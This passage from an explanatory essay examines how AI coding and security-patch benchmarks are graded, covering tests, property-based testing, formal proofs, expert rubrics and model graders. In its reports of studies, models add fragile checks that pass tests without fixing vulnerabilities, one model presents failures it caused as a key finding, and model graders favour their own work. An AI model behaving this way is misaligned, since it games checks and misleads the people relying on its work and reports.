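Some of the patches the maintainers rejected didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and a better test suite might have caught those. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch on only one task. This suggests that wrong rejections by the tests are rare, but with so few tasks the true rate could be as high as 19%.

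METR doesn't claim that the models can't write mergeable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after review, and better instructions might remove many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

### Security patches

A security patch can block the known attack without fixing the flaw, as in the earlier example of deleting every `../` from a file request.

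In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of 1Password looked for such fixes in patches that ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for six serious vulnerabilities. The vulnerabilities were disclosed in spring 2026, in software that included Chrome and the Linux kernel. The researchers varied the instructions, and in some runs they let the models keep revising a patch with help from an automatic check. They counted a patch as a success only if it closed every known route of attack and caused no unwanted change in the program's behaviour.

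Both models had a low success rate. They often closed only some of the routes, or added fragile checks that passed the tests without removing the cause. The researchers concluded that highly automated patching is currently more likely to cause or hide problems than to fix the vulnerability.

That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. The researchers chose six vulnerabilities that needed complicated fixes, and running many attempts on them doesn't make the sample larger. The two models also did most of the grading. The study is more useful as a list of ways a security patch can pass its tests and still be unsafe.

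### Properties that hold for every input

Testers call a statement that must be true for every input a property. Two of them appeared earlier: the largest number must be in the list, and nothing in the list may be larger. In property-based testing, software checks such properties on inputs that it generates itself. Hypothesis, a Python library that supplied three of the tasks in METR's 2025 study, is a popular tool for it. A test of the largest-number function could look like this:

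```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers(), min_size=1))
def test_largest(numbers):
    result = largest(numbers)
    assert result in numbers
    assert all(n <= result for n in numbers)
```

By default, Hypothesis generates 100 lists of integers and checks both conditions on each. When it finds a list that fails, it looks for a simpler one that also fails. For the faulty function that starts its running maximum at 0, the simplest failing list is [-1]. The function returns 0, which isn't in the list.

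Many programs have properties that are easier to state than their correct outputs. For example, a program that saves data should be able to read it back unchanged. Checking this property might have caught the Django patch that wrote session data the existing code couldn't decode.

The checks take seconds to run. Most of the effort goes into thinking of the properties, and an incomplete set lets wrong programs pass. If the test above had only its last line, the faulty function would pass on every list, because 0 is larger than any negative number.

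The generated inputs can also miss the fault. If a function that finds the largest number in a list starts its running maximum at −1,000, it gives the wrong answer when every number is below −1,000, but lists of numbers close to zero won't reveal this. And a property can be too strict. When Python saves a tuple as JSON and loads it back, the tuple becomes a list, so a program that saves data correctly can fail a test that checks for exactly the same data.

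### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover all inputs at once. The programmer writes a formal specification consisting of preconditions, which define the allowed inputs, and postconditions, which define what must be true of the output. A program called a verifier then checks that the code meets the postconditions for every allowed input.

For a loop, the programmer usually has to give the verifier an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. In the correct largest-number function, the invariant can be that the running maximum is in the list and is at least as large as every number examined so far. This is true at the start, when the maximum is the first element, and each step keeps it true. By the end, the function has examined every number, so the maximum is the largest number in the list. For the faulty function, the proof fails at the start, because its initial maximum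 of 0 may not be in the list.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, built a benchmark of 1,006 contest problems with specifications, programs and proofs for Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. They tested ten models in May 2026, and GPT-5.5 did best:

| Task | GPT-5.5's success rate |
|---|---|
| Write the program | 97.5% |
| Write the formal specification | 57.2% |
| Write the proof | 13.8% |
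| Write all three for the same problem | 6.8% |

A benchmark that required proofs would therefore have rejected most of GPT-5.5's correct programs. Newer models may do much better, but proofs are also a lot of work for people. The longest program in VeriContest has 334 lines and the longest proof 1,769. The team excluded problems that needed decimal numbers or certain complex data structures, because Verus supports only part of Rust. They also discarded any problem that a coding agent couldn't verify in 20 minutes and a person couldn't then finish in another 20.

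When the verifier accepts a proof, the remaining risk is mostly in the specification. Suppose the only postcondition for the largest-number task is that no number in the list exceeds the result. The faulty function meets this condition for every list, so a programmer could write a valid proof for a buggy program.

The same thing happened in VeriContest. In one problem, a program must find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 twice if the number is missing. The original specification didn't require each position to be −1 or at least 0, so it accepted the impossible answer [-9, -8].

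Xie and colleagues found this mistake by testing the specifications. They generated thousands of wrong answers by slightly altering correct programs and outputs, then checked whether the postconditions rejected them. This exposed 60 incomplete postconditions, which were then revised. The method is essentially mutation testing applied to a specification, and it has the same limit, since it finds a gap only if the postcondition accepts one of the wrong answers.

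### Expert grading

Experts can judge work that nobody knows how to specify formally. Epoch AI did this with tasks from its own work, such as designing charts and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes grading the results against a rubric of the criteria that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% means Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

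In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The experiment could easily have passed a test that checked only whether it ran and produced a report.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure, because an employee's work at that level would be sent back for revision. The criteria a model meets may also be the easy ones.

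Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks.

Automatic grading does not explain the whole difference, because the index also combines different subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but behind it on software, so some of this difference was already visible in benchmarks. The October round also had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so going from 0% to 100% on one of them would raise a simple average by nine points.

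Expert grading is slow and has to be repeated for each new model. Experts also disagree. METR's maintainers, for example, disagreed with earlier decisions in their own projects. A detailed rubric makes grading more consistent, but someone still has to decide what goes into it.

### Model graders and tests that adapt

Two benchmarks released in June 2026 use language models to do some of an expert reviewer's work. Most information about them comes from the companies that made them.

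Cognition's FrontierCode divides its criteria into blockers, which a patch must meet to be mergeable, and others that affect only the score. Ordinary tests check whether the patch works. Other automatic checks verify that the patch changes only permitted files and that the agent's own tests fail on the original code, as tests of a real fix should. A language model judges qualities such as readability against written instructions from the project's maintainers.

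In one task, a C++ program has to send all its warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same either way, so no test of the output could catch this. But if a developer later changes the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line will go there. One of the blockers requires the whole message to go through the function, so the patch fails.

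To avoid false rejections in FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues at Cognition also built a tool in which a language model edits the tests, or sometimes the submitted program, so that the two work together. With a tool like this, a correct patch for pylint-4551 wouldn't have to use the name `get_annotation` to pass.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) has an agent follow experts' instructions to write tests that fit each submission. This allows much shorter task descriptions. Snorkel AI compares a SWE-bench Pro description of 6,008 characters, which names dozens of functions and other parts of the code, with one of its own that has 639 characters and names none.

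To count as a "tasteful solve", a patch must pass both the fixed and the adapted tests and meet four further thresholds, including limits on bloat and a minimum score for following the project's practices. Claude Opus 4.8 led the early leaderboard with 24.0%. This score is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the failed patches didn't work and how many narrowly missed a threshold for taste.

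Adapting the tests creates new sources of error. A model that edits a test to fit a patch may remove the check that would have caught a bug, and a model that edits the program may accidentally fix a bug in it. Two patches for the same task may also be run against tests of different difficulty.

Model graders can be biased too. In the 1Password study, Mierczuk and colleagues found a systematic difference in how the two models graded their own patches, so they had each model grade both sets and averaged the results. Averaging reduces the effect of one model's leniency, but it can't correct a mistake that both models make. Hong found that models preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious problem if the grader comes from the same company as the model being graded.

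Cognition's main evidence for its methods is a comparison with other benchmarks, which it reports in one place as an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro and in another as 81% fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks. The first figure covers only false acceptances, while the second also includes false rejections, so readers can't tell which kind of error the methods reduced.

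### The case for tests

Given these problems, tests are still worth using for whatever they can check. They run quickly, and anyone can reuse them on a new system without hiring reviewers. If a maintainer needed 15 minutes per patch, reviewing 400 passing patches from one model would take 100 hours, and reviewing as many from the next model would take another 100. Good tests take a lot of work to write, but that work doesn't grow with each new model.

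A test result is also easier to dispute than a grader's score. A failing test comes with an input and an output that anyone can reproduce, so a developer can show whether the program or the test is wrong. Anyone can confirm the mistake in SWE-bench Pro's flipt test this way. A score of 2 out of 5 for taste gives a developer much less to check.

METR raises the possibility that documentation and formatting, which tests don't check, will matter less when AI systems do most of the maintenance, but considers this somewhat unlikely because both seem useful in any large project. SWE-Gate suggests that developers can turn many reviewers' requests into tests after reviewers make those requests.

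Tests are poorly suited to judging qualities such as readability and sensible design. A benchmark needs people or models to grade these, and it is better to report their grades separately from the test results so that readers can see whether a low score comes from broken code or from a disagreement about style.

### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for reporting any of these scores. The audit trail would include the hidden requirements and the second score mentioned earlier, along with how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, what the makers did to limit leaks into training data, and how much uncertainty remains.

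Much of this information already exists for SWE-bench Verified, but it is scattered across several papers and company posts. Collected in one place, it might include:

| Part of the record | Example from SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Review | 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks to get 500. A later audit of 138 found 82 with material flaws. |
| Unstated requirements | One pylint task needs a function called `get_annotation`. |
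| Leakage | All three models that OpenAI questioned could reproduce reference patches or exact wording for some tasks. |
| Uncertainty | The best and worst of ten runs by the same agent differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points. |
| Second score | The top 30 systems average about 75% on all tasks and 88% on the 383 that two model judges did not flag as too strict. |

The second score also needs an explanation, since the flagged tasks may also be harder. Researchers could calculate such a score from OpenAI's audits only if they knew which tasks the reviewers judged faulty. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its overall findings on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro but not the labels for individual tasks.

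The same rule would apply to companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't check at all. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no results for other companies' models and didn't describe the tasks or explain how it had vetted them.

If a benchmark's developers publish everything, future models may train on its tasks. Cognition keeps FrontierCode private for this reason, which also makes it hard to audit. Epoch AI now reviews benchmarks and publishes a verdict on each. Its page *FrontierCode 1.1* gives the verdict "Not enough info". Mantell and Stewart report that in one round of reviews, four other benchmarks were rated "Flawed" or "Verified", and four more also lacked enough information.

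The people who run a private benchmark could still publish its error rates, the number of tasks they removed and the results of an outside review. If a language model does some of the grading, they should also publish the model's name and version, its instructions and how often it agrees with human reviewers. Otherwise a company could raise or lower every score by changing the grader, even if the code being graded stayed the same.
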